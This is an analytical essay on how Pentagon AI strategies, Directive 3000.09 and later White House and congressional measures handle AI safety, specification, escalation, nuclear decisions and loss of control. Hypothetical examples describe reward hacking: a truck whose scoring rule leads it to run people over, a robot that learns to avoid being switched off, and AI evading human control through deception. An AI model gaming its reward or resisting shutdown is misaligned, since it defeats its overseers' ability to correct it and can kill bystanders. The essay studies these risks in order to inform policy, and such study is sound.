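It makes sense to demand more of software that acts alone, but the most demanding requirement, analysis of the code, is the least useful for machine learning. Green, a Navy safety engineer giving personal views, pointed out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (2023) that the standard had no guidance on AI. Green quoted the cover letter of a January 2021 draft revision, in which the Air Force called the existing guidance "woefully lacking."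 The drafters had begun work on a separate criticality index for AI, and a Navy colleague of Green's had proposed 14 tasks for checking AI functions, from requirements through testing.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. Almost four years after the draft, the Department had still not decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one written outside the government. The manual on testing AI came out two months later, in December 2024, and gave testers some of the missing guidance. Unlike a safety standard, though, a test manual only covers how to measure a system's behavior, not which hazards to look for or who accepts the risk.

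### Safety in AI research

CSET divides AI safety into problems of robustness, assurance and specification. Its use of "assurance" is narrower than the Pentagon's and mostly concerns whether people can understand and check what a model is doing. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used the similar headings of robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what people want instead of following a fixed formula.

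The truck detector that failed in the forest had a robustness problem. Its developers would also have had an assurance problem if they could not tell it was relying on shadows. CSET defines specification as conveying to a system "what exactly its designers would like it to do."

A specification fault can remain even if engineers solve the other two problems. Suppose the driverless truck's developers reward it for punctual deliveries and subtract points for hard braking, which damages cargo. Training might then produce software that treats doubtful shapes on the road as shadows, because doing so earns the highest score. The truck could behave this way consistently in every kind of terrain, without enemy interference, and its developers could see exactly how it reached each decision. It would be robust and understandable, but it would still run people over because its developers chose the wrong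 scoring rule.

In the 2018 strategy, the Department addressed the first two problems by promising research on robust and explainable AI. It came closest to addressing specification when it asked for "less unexpected behavior," since a badly chosen goal can cause unexpected behavior. The 2020 ethical principles cover much the same problems. The "governable" principle requires a way to stop a system pursuing the wrong goal, but doesn't require anyone to check the goal beforehand. Validation comes closer to addressing specification, since a trial could reveal that the truck is dangerous if the testers put enough realistic dummies in its path.

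Leaving specification out was reasonable in 2018. CSET notes that some goals are fairly easy to describe, such as finding the tiles in an image that contain a traffic light. Most of the JAIC's early work had similarly clear goals, such as "find the part that will fail." The omission matters more now that the Department is buying agents that plan and act. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum mentions the problem only in the phrase "imperfect alignment," if at all.

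Some of the Pentagon's safety engineers had taken specification more seriously. Green's slides used a fictional office-cleaning robot to explain five problems from AI research, including "reward hacking," in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The slides also reproduced a list of hazard causes by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School, which included training a model with the wrong "cost function," the formula that defines success.

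Other safety specialists object to treating alignment as part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that doing so confuses what a system is for with what it must never do. "Deliver the supplies by dawn" is a system requirement, while "do not hit anyone" is a safety requirement. If safety just means meeting the designers' intent, a company can call its product safe because it does what the company wanted. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies a similar criticism to defense, arguing that the loose use of "safety" in AI has helped technologists promote frameworks that depart from established military standards.

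The distinction is useful, especially for a buyer who has to judge a vendor's claims. But specification is still a problem, because developers also have to get a learning system to follow the safety requirement. If they use a penalty for collisions, they can set the penalty too low or measure collisions badly. A hazard analysis would establish that the truck must not hit people, and specification research would help make sure that training achieves this.

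The Pentagon's texts mostly fit the "Engineering Conception" described in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the view that AI safety is a largely technical branch of safety engineering. This view excludes some projects that a broader definition, based on preventing harm from AI, would include.

### Research programs and the CNA plan

Pentagon-funded research followed a similar pattern. In its 2018 summary, the Department of Defense singled out DARPA's work on explainable AI, part of a multi-year campaign called AI Next. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program studied how to keep showing that a system is safe while it continues to learn. Another program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, worked on defenses against inputs designed to fool a model. All three were mainly about robustness or people's ability to understand and check a system, rather than about choosing the right goal.

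In War on the Rocks' *AI Safety*, Larry Lewis, a researcher at the nonprofit CNA, gave the Department credit for its explainability work. If an AI system does something wrong in a test, an explanation can help engineers find the cause and fix it. But Lewis thought such steps fell well short of a systematic effort to identify and reduce the risks.

In October 2019, CNA published a 54-page safety plan for the Navy that used a fuller definition of AI safety than the strategy did. Its examples of safety failures were civilian casualties, attacks on friendly forces and accidental escalation that leads to international instability and conflict. It separated the risks of AI in general, such as bias, from those of particular military uses, such as autonomous systems and decision aids. This division helps to assign the work, because the Navy would need companies and universities to help with the general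 risks but could study the military ones through its own experiments.

CNA's definition also covers a danger that MIL-STD-882E handles badly. If a drone strays across a border and flies back with nobody hurt and nothing damaged, the event looks negligible on the standard's severity scale, even if the neighboring country puts its forces on alert. An engineer could add the possible deaths in a resulting war, but would have little basis for estimating their probability.

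CNA complained that safety could look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics." The Defense Department had asked the Defense Innovation Board for ethical principles and was discussing hiring ethicists, but had taken no comparable steps on AI safety. Safety needs different experts, since a philosopher who can help decide whether a kind of strike is acceptable probably can't work out why a detector fails in snow. CNA acknowledged that the Department already had strong general safety practices, including rigorous requirements, testing and legal reviews, but its complaint was about risks specific to AI. A few months later, the Department adopted ethical principles that put safety under "reliable," as one of three qualities to test.

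Lewis also offered some support for the Department's claim that AI could spare civilians. CNA had studied the causes of more than 1,000 incidents, and the War on the Rocks article lists ways AI might have helped, such as recognizing hospitals or noticing that people had moved into a target area. This is better than the 2018 summary's unsupported assertion, but it identifies opportunities without showing that any system has saved lives.

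### Counting the words

The Department's wording changed between strategies. The counts below cover each document, including headings and notes but not tables of contents.

| Word and its variants | 2018 summary | 2023 strategy | January 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI safety" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Robust | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Responsible | 9 | 31 | 2 |
| Accelerate | 8 | 9 | 24 |
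| Speed | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The 2023 strategy uses the word "safety" once, where the Department of Defense credits the 2018 strategy with emphasizing leadership in "military ethics and AI safety." "Robust" appears three times, describing processes, "campaigns of learning" and a national ecosystem, but never an AI system. In the 2018 summary, all four uses of "robust" are about AI.

The 2023 strategy uses "accelerate" and "speed" 19 times, up from 14 in the 2018 summary, but it is also roughly 40 percent longer, so the rate is about the same. Use of "responsible" grew much faster. Eight of its 31 uses in 2023 are about ordinary duties, such as which office is responsible for a dataset, but the other 23 are still more than double the 2018 figure. The Department of War memorandum uses "accelerate" and "speed" 28 times in a text about half as long as the 2018 summary, which is about four times the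 summary's rate.

### A new label or a new policy

The term "AI safety" may have disappeared in 2023 only because the Department had started calling it "Responsible AI". If the two terms meant the same thing, a program manager would have had the same duties under either one.

But the Department also dropped some of the content. In 2018 it wrote about "unintended engagements," civilian casualties and accidents. In 2023 it mentioned no unintended outcome except bias, and referred to civilians only as its own employees. It no longer promised research on spoofing and explainable AI. The only reference to deaths in 2023 is in an appendix, where data owners are to ask whether flawed assumptions could have "potentially fatal outcomes."

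The best defense of the 2023 text is that these subjects belonged in other documents. It was a strategy for adoption, and it cites a separate 2022 roadmap for trusted AI and autonomy in a footnote. DeLuca and Vega report that in September 2023, two months before the strategy came out, the Department also amended the safety standard MIL-STD-882E to cover the mitigation of civilian harm. This matters more to engineers than a passage in a strategy would, because a contract can require them to follow the standard.

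The change was partly one of labeling, but it also made the strategy a worse guide to priorities. An official who read only the 2023 text would learn that AI should be fast and responsible, but not that it might kill the wrong people. The engineering standard was little help on AI, because the Department had amended it to address civilian harm while still working out what the standard should require of machine learning.

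Relying on one label also made the commitment easier to undo. When Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" in 2026, his memorandum contained no other language about safety. The White House added some in NSPM-11 five months later. Its requirement that AI be "steerable" comes close to covering the specification problem, which the Pentagon's strategies had left out.

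## Whether loss of control or catastrophe appeared

People can lose control of a single weapon, of an escalating crisis, or of a highly capable AI that stops following their directions. The Pentagon has had binding rules about control of individual weapons since 2012. It mostly received advice on escalation, and it made a commitment on nuclear weapons in 2022. Its AI strategies never discuss losing control of a highly capable AI, except possibly in one unexplained phrase from 2018.

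| Risk | Main texts | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One weapon attacks the wrong target or nobody can stop it | Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised January 2023) | Binds the Department |
| A crisis escalates faster than people can manage | Defense Innovation Board (2019); National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Advice |
| AI takes over part of a decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear Posture Review (2022); US declaration on military AI (February 2023) | Policy commitment; nonbinding declaration |
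| Highly capable AI escapes human direction | A phrase in the 2018 AI strategy; White House memorandum (October 2024); defense act for fiscal 2026 | Unexplained; presidential order, since replaced; law creating a committee |

### One weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator." The definition doesn't require AI. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out that two radar-hunting drones the Air Force cancelled in the 1980s would have met it without using AI.

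The directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," which are uses of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Its definition of failure covers coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield." By that definition, a truck detector that stops working in a forest has failed, even though nothing in it broke.

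Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a set area for two hours and attacks any enemy missile launcher it finds, without human approval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised directive that Kathleen Hicks approved, requires three senior officials to agree before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and they must see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

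The drone then goes through developmental and operational testing against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials review it again before troops receive it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition instead of the under secretary for research. By then, testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. These rules apply to every purchasing route, including the fast ones.

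If the Army later retrains the drone to work over forests, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work. If the new version differs enough from the one officials approved, it needs both reviews again. This rule is sensible for machine learning, but it could slow the rapid updates the Department wanted in its 2023 adoption strategy.

The directive requires the drone to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input. Operators also need "clear procedures" for switching its functions on and off, but the directive does not require that someone be able to call the drone back at any moment. Operators may be unable to reach it by radio after launch, so the limits on time and area may be the only thing that ends the attack.

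### What the 2023 revision changed

Officials presented the revision as an update. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article by the Pentagon's own news service, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged (Garamone, 2023). Hicks said the revised policy would help the United States lead in "not only developing and deploying new systems, but also safety" (Edwards, 2023). Breaking Defense found that experts saw no major new limits in the revision, though they liked its flowchart and its working group for answering programs' questions. But several wording changes affect what "control" can mean.

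| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | "loss of control of the system" (11 times) | Absent; mentions "interference by unauthorized parties" |
| What testing should achieve | "ensure" that weapons work as intended | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Unintended engagement | Force "resulting in damage" to the wrong target | Force "against" the wrong target |
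| Drone loses its radio link | Must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver of senior review | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception |

In three of the 11 places, the Department of Defense wrote about loss of control "to unauthorized parties," such as a hacker who takes over a drone. The other eight lack that qualifier and may mean the same thing, but a tester could also have read them as covering a weapon that its own operators could not stop.

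The 2023 wording is broader in one way, since an enemy can interfere with a weapon without taking it over, but it covers only cases that involve an outsider. The revision removed the phrase that most directly described a weapon ignoring its own crew, though the directive still treats this as a failure and the duty to guard against it remains.

"Sufficient confidence" is more honest wording than "ensure," because no finite number of trials can ensure anything. The Department of Defense also added that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" and not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The directive doesn't give a figure for acceptable levels. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," which testers would need in order to fail a weapon that slightly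 exceeded the acceptable risk.

The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement drops the 2012 requirement that damage result. It therefore covers a case where a missile locks onto an airliner but misses, which investigators would want to study.

The 2012 rule on lost communications applied to armed drones whose operators choose the targets. It explicitly required designers to prevent these drones from accidentally choosing their own targets when communications were lost. That explicit requirement no longer exists, and designers now have to treat this as one of many failures to make acceptably rare. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed needed senior review in 2012 and still does.

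The change to the waiver matters less than it seems because another paragraph still requires legal reviews and the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is a bigger threat to those rules because it could waive them.

### Who goes through the review

A strict review protects people only if weapons go through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. It also reported that when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Some reviews may have been classified, or the services may have avoided building weapons that needed one.

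The exemptions are another possible reason. Human-supervised weapons can skip the review if they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Such exemptions make sense because a ship's crew cannot approve each shot during a missile attack. But a service or agency has to ask before the working group will advise on whether a weapon needs review, so program managers who want to save time have some incentive to decide for themselves that their weapon is exempt.

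The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. A separate program that suggests targets for people to approve probably falls outside it, even if they approve them in seconds.

The White House's NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until early September 2026 to update the directive, but it does not appear to have published a new version. The Pentagon may struggle to define even basic terms. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that "no one can agree on what 'autonomous weapons' means" and favored an update over a complete rewrite.

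### A crisis that moves too fast

People could lose control of a crisis even if every weapon in it worked as intended. In its 2019 supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board called this a "flash war," by analogy with the stock market's flash crashes. In one such crash, on May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points in minutes, before it recovered most of the loss.

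A made-up example shows how this could happen with cyber weapons. Two countries have programs that respond to an attack by disrupting the computers it came from. Each program takes half a second to respond and makes its response 20 percent stronger than the attack it received. In the ten seconds an officer might take to read the alert, the programs exchange 20 responses, and the last is 38 times as strong as the original attack (1.2 to the 20th power).

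If both programs had a rule against exceeding twice the strength of the original attack, they would reach the limit in about two seconds. If only one had the rule, the exchange would stop growing, but the country with the rule would keep receiving slightly stronger attacks than it launched. A commander might therefore refuse the limit unless the rival accepted it too.

The Board linked the danger to speed of adoption, warning that "time pressures on the development and deployment of poorly understood systems" could lead to accidents or unexpected interactions between systems. It also worried that the speed of AI systems in use may leave leaders too little time to find an "off-ramp," such as a private message offering to stand down. Threats may also become harder to interpret. A country can see a rival's tanks at its border and guess what they mean, but it may not know what a piece of software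 can do or who is operating it.

The Department did not turn most of this advice into rules. It dropped the word "escalatory" when it adopted the Board's principles. The Board also wanted the Pentagon's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, to fund research on escalation and on commitments that could benefit rival countries. In its AI strategy the year before, the Department had come closest to the subject by promising to consider "emergent effects" and to reduce "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents" through openness about research.

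The National Security Commission on AI was more specific in its March 2021 final report. It wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and China. It suggested that countries could agree on automatic tripwires to stop their systems from escalating a conflict without human approval. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that other countries would comply. The Commission could only recommend these measures. Tripwires would also be hard to verify, since a country could remove one with a software update.

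In February 2023, the State Department released a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. It called on countries to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These measures make individual systems safer, but they would not have stopped the two cyber programs, because both did only what their designers intended. The declaration is not legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

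### Nuclear weapons

The 2018 and 2023 AI strategies do not mention nuclear weapons. The Defense Innovation Board mentioned them, mostly in a footnote. In August 2019, two scholars associated with the Air Force had proposed that the United States use AI in its nuclear command system, in a system like Russia's "dead hand," which is meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack kills the leadership. The board noted that Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary, had both publicly said they personally opposed deploying such systems.

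In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon formally committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended a public statement of this kind 19 months earlier, so in this case advice about a catastrophic risk became policy.

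The word "informing" is important because an AI system could influence a nuclear decision long before anyone prepares to launch a weapon. Suppose a program checks satellite data for missile launches once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in 10 million checks. It would produce a false alarm about once every 19 years. The person who receives the alarm may have only minutes to decide whether to believe a program that had always been right for those 19 years.

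In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A human in the loop protects against such errors only if that person has independent evidence, enough time and permission to disagree with the machine. The commitment requires a human in the loop but does not guarantee those conditions.

The February 2023 declaration asked other countries to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version that November omitted this request. Congress later included a statement of policy in the defense act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the policy statement nor the agreement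 includes a way to check how much AI a country uses in its warning systems.

### Highly capable AI

In the summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense promised to act on "both near- and long-term AI safety." AI researchers were already using similar words to separate the faults of existing systems from the possible dangers of much more capable ones. The phrase may refer to that distinction, or it could mean safety research that will take many years. None of the six actions that follow it concerns highly capable AI, and similar expressions elsewhere in the summary refer to long-term research in general.

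The Defense Innovation Board came closer to discussing loss of control. One of its examples of how AI could fail was "the ability of the system to modify itself." It also discussed research on "safe interruptibility," which concerns switching off systems that learn by trial and error. Suppose a cargo robot earns points for each box it moves, and someone often switches it off near a doorway. The robot earns nothing while it is off, so it may learn to avoid the doorway, even though nobody rewarded it for staying on. The board called interrupting such systems without spoiling what they learn "no easy task," but cited work showing that some can learn to behave well despite interruptions.

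This research was relevant to much more capable systems, which might find better ways to avoid being switched off than the robot did. The Board recommended an academic research program on AI safety, security and robustness, along with an annual conference. The principles the Department adopted require a way to deactivate systems, but they do not mention that a system might learn to avoid being deactivated.

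The National Security Commission on AI also discussed the subject briefly in its 2021 report. It wrote that more general AI could bring sudden leaps in capability and new risks, and that keeping systems in line with people's goals and values might require new policies and technical advances. It advised the government to monitor progress, which was a modest recommendation but more than the Pentagon had written on the subject in any of its strategies.

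The full text of the 2023 adoption strategy contains nothing about loss of control, escalation or AI with general abilities. In the nearest passage, on risk, the Department of Defense wrote that the "nonlinear evolution of these technologies" would be hard to foresee, "especially for resource planning."

Pentagon reviewers cleared the strategy for publication on June 27, four months before Hicks published it, so it could not have addressed two later texts on these risks without being reopened. Three days before publication, Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined one class of powerful models partly by their potential to evade human control through deception. The day before publication, the United States joined other governments at Bletchley Park in Britain in declaring that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. The strategy could, however, have addressed the March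 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which the Pentagon's chief information officer had already rejected.

The phrase "imperfect alignment" in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum may refer to loss of control. If so, the memorandum is the first of the Department's AI strategies to mention that risk in recognizable terms, and it does so only to rank it below the risk of moving slowly.

### The case that racing makes this worse

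Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warned the Pentagon about losing control before it published its first AI strategy. His warning came in a 2018 paper for CNAS, *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*. The Defense Innovation Board cited the paper beside the passage on flash war.

Danzig mainly argued that technological superiority is not the same as safety. Complex new technologies bring accidents, sabotage, misunderstandings and unforeseen effects. He thought keeping a person in the decision was less reassuring than it sounds, because the person depends on machines for information and may have little time. He was also concerned about technologies whose accidents cross borders, such as engineered viruses and computer worms, because even a careful country can suffer from a rival's mistake.

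Suppose five countries each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing an accident that harms all of them. The chance of at least one such accident in ten years is about 64 percent. If one country makes its own systems perfectly safe, the chance falls only to about 55 percent. Danzig therefore wanted countries to plan for accidents together, including with their opponents.

Paul Scharre (2023), who wrote a commentary on the revised directive, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original. In a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Killer Apps*, he argued that falling behind in AI was less dangerous than believing there was a race, because that belief could push every country to deploy unsafe systems. In his argument, this could happen even without reckless leaders, as long as they thought their rivals would cut corners.

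Suppose rushing a system into service raises the chance of a disastrous failure from 1 percent to 10 percent. Suppose also that when only one country rushes, it becomes 20 percentage points less likely to lose a war and its rival, which tests fully, becomes 20 points more likely to lose. If leaders consider losing a war and a disastrous failure equally bad, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, each faces a 10 percent chance of disaster instead of 1 percent, and neither gains an advantage.

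If the penalty for being late is only five points, the result reverses and both countries do better by testing. The break-even penalty is nine points, the amount of risk that testing removes. Scharre's argument is therefore strongest where a few months could decide a war. Overestimating the rival's speed can have the same effect as a real race, because leaders act on the harm they expect from delay.

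### Two replies

One reply is that commanders don't want weapons they cannot control, because an unreliable weapon can kill the troops who use it and makes a plan harder to carry out. Armed forces also have long experience with dangerous equipment. The Defense Innovation Board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had sailed for more than five decades without a reactor accident that harmed human health or marine life.

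This is a good reason to expect commanders to demand tests for faults they can foresee, but it is less reassuring about faults that appear only in combat. In 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot was an established weapon that commanders had accepted, and a later Pentagon review found that its crews had learned to trust its software too much.

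The reply also works poorly for escalation. A commander suffers directly when a drone attacks friendly troops, but a program that responds forcefully to cyberattacks may look like a success until the crisis is out of control. The reply works poorly, too, for damage that falls mainly on other countries.

The other reply is that these strategies dealt with narrow systems. Software that predicts when a helicopter part will fail cannot make plans or resist its operators, so a chapter on AI escaping human direction would have been a distraction in 2018. This is largely right about the JAIC's early projects. It is less convincing for November 2023, when the Department was already looking for uses for language models, and it hardly works for 2026, when the Department is building agents to help plan and carry out attacks. The reply does not address the danger of a flash war in any of these years,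 because two simple programs can escalate a conflict.

Danzig and Scharre give reason to think that a strategy based on speed should have addressed the possibility of catastrophe, because each country's hurry affects the risks that the others take. They do not show that the Pentagon's strategies made a catastrophe likely.

### Official attention since 2024

The White House acted first, in October 2024, when Biden signed a national security memorandum directing the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test leading models for dangerous abilities. These included carrying out harmful actions autonomously and automating the development of other models that could do so. An accompanying framework barred agencies, including the Pentagon, from using AI to remove the human from critical nuclear decisions, which gave the 2022 commitment the force of a presidential prohibition.

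The memorandum also pressed agencies to adopt AI faster, so it did not treat speed as incompatible with safety. Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced it. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described the new order mainly as an instruction to speed up. But the order also requires AI to be steerable and controllable, which still addresses part of the problem, and this requirement applies directly to the Pentagon.

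Congress gave the Pentagon a more specific task in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must study how AI more advanced than today's might develop, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. It must also examine what rivals are doing and propose how the Department should adopt and oversee such systems.

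This is the first law to require the Pentagon's top leaders to plan for AI of this kind. The Department does not appear to have announced any meetings or findings. The committee can propose policy, but the law does not give it power to stop a project.

*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a September survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of people losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Department. Their answers are personal opinions, but they make it harder to argue that only people outside the Department worry about losing control of AI.

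The government's use of the term "super intelligence" is poor evidence that it has similar concerns. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, but the government now uses it in place of "artificial intelligence," although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

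The Pentagon has renamed the CDAO, its chief AI office, the "Super Intelligence Office." Officials said the office's mission did not change, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). A contract for "super intelligence" may therefore be for ordinary maintenance software.

The accord itself could matter more for safety. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that a White House task force is carrying it out with six leading developers, and that the government may let companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. Those standards could affect the models the Pentagon buys, but they would come from the companies selling those models. The Pentagon's own committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and expires at the end of that year.
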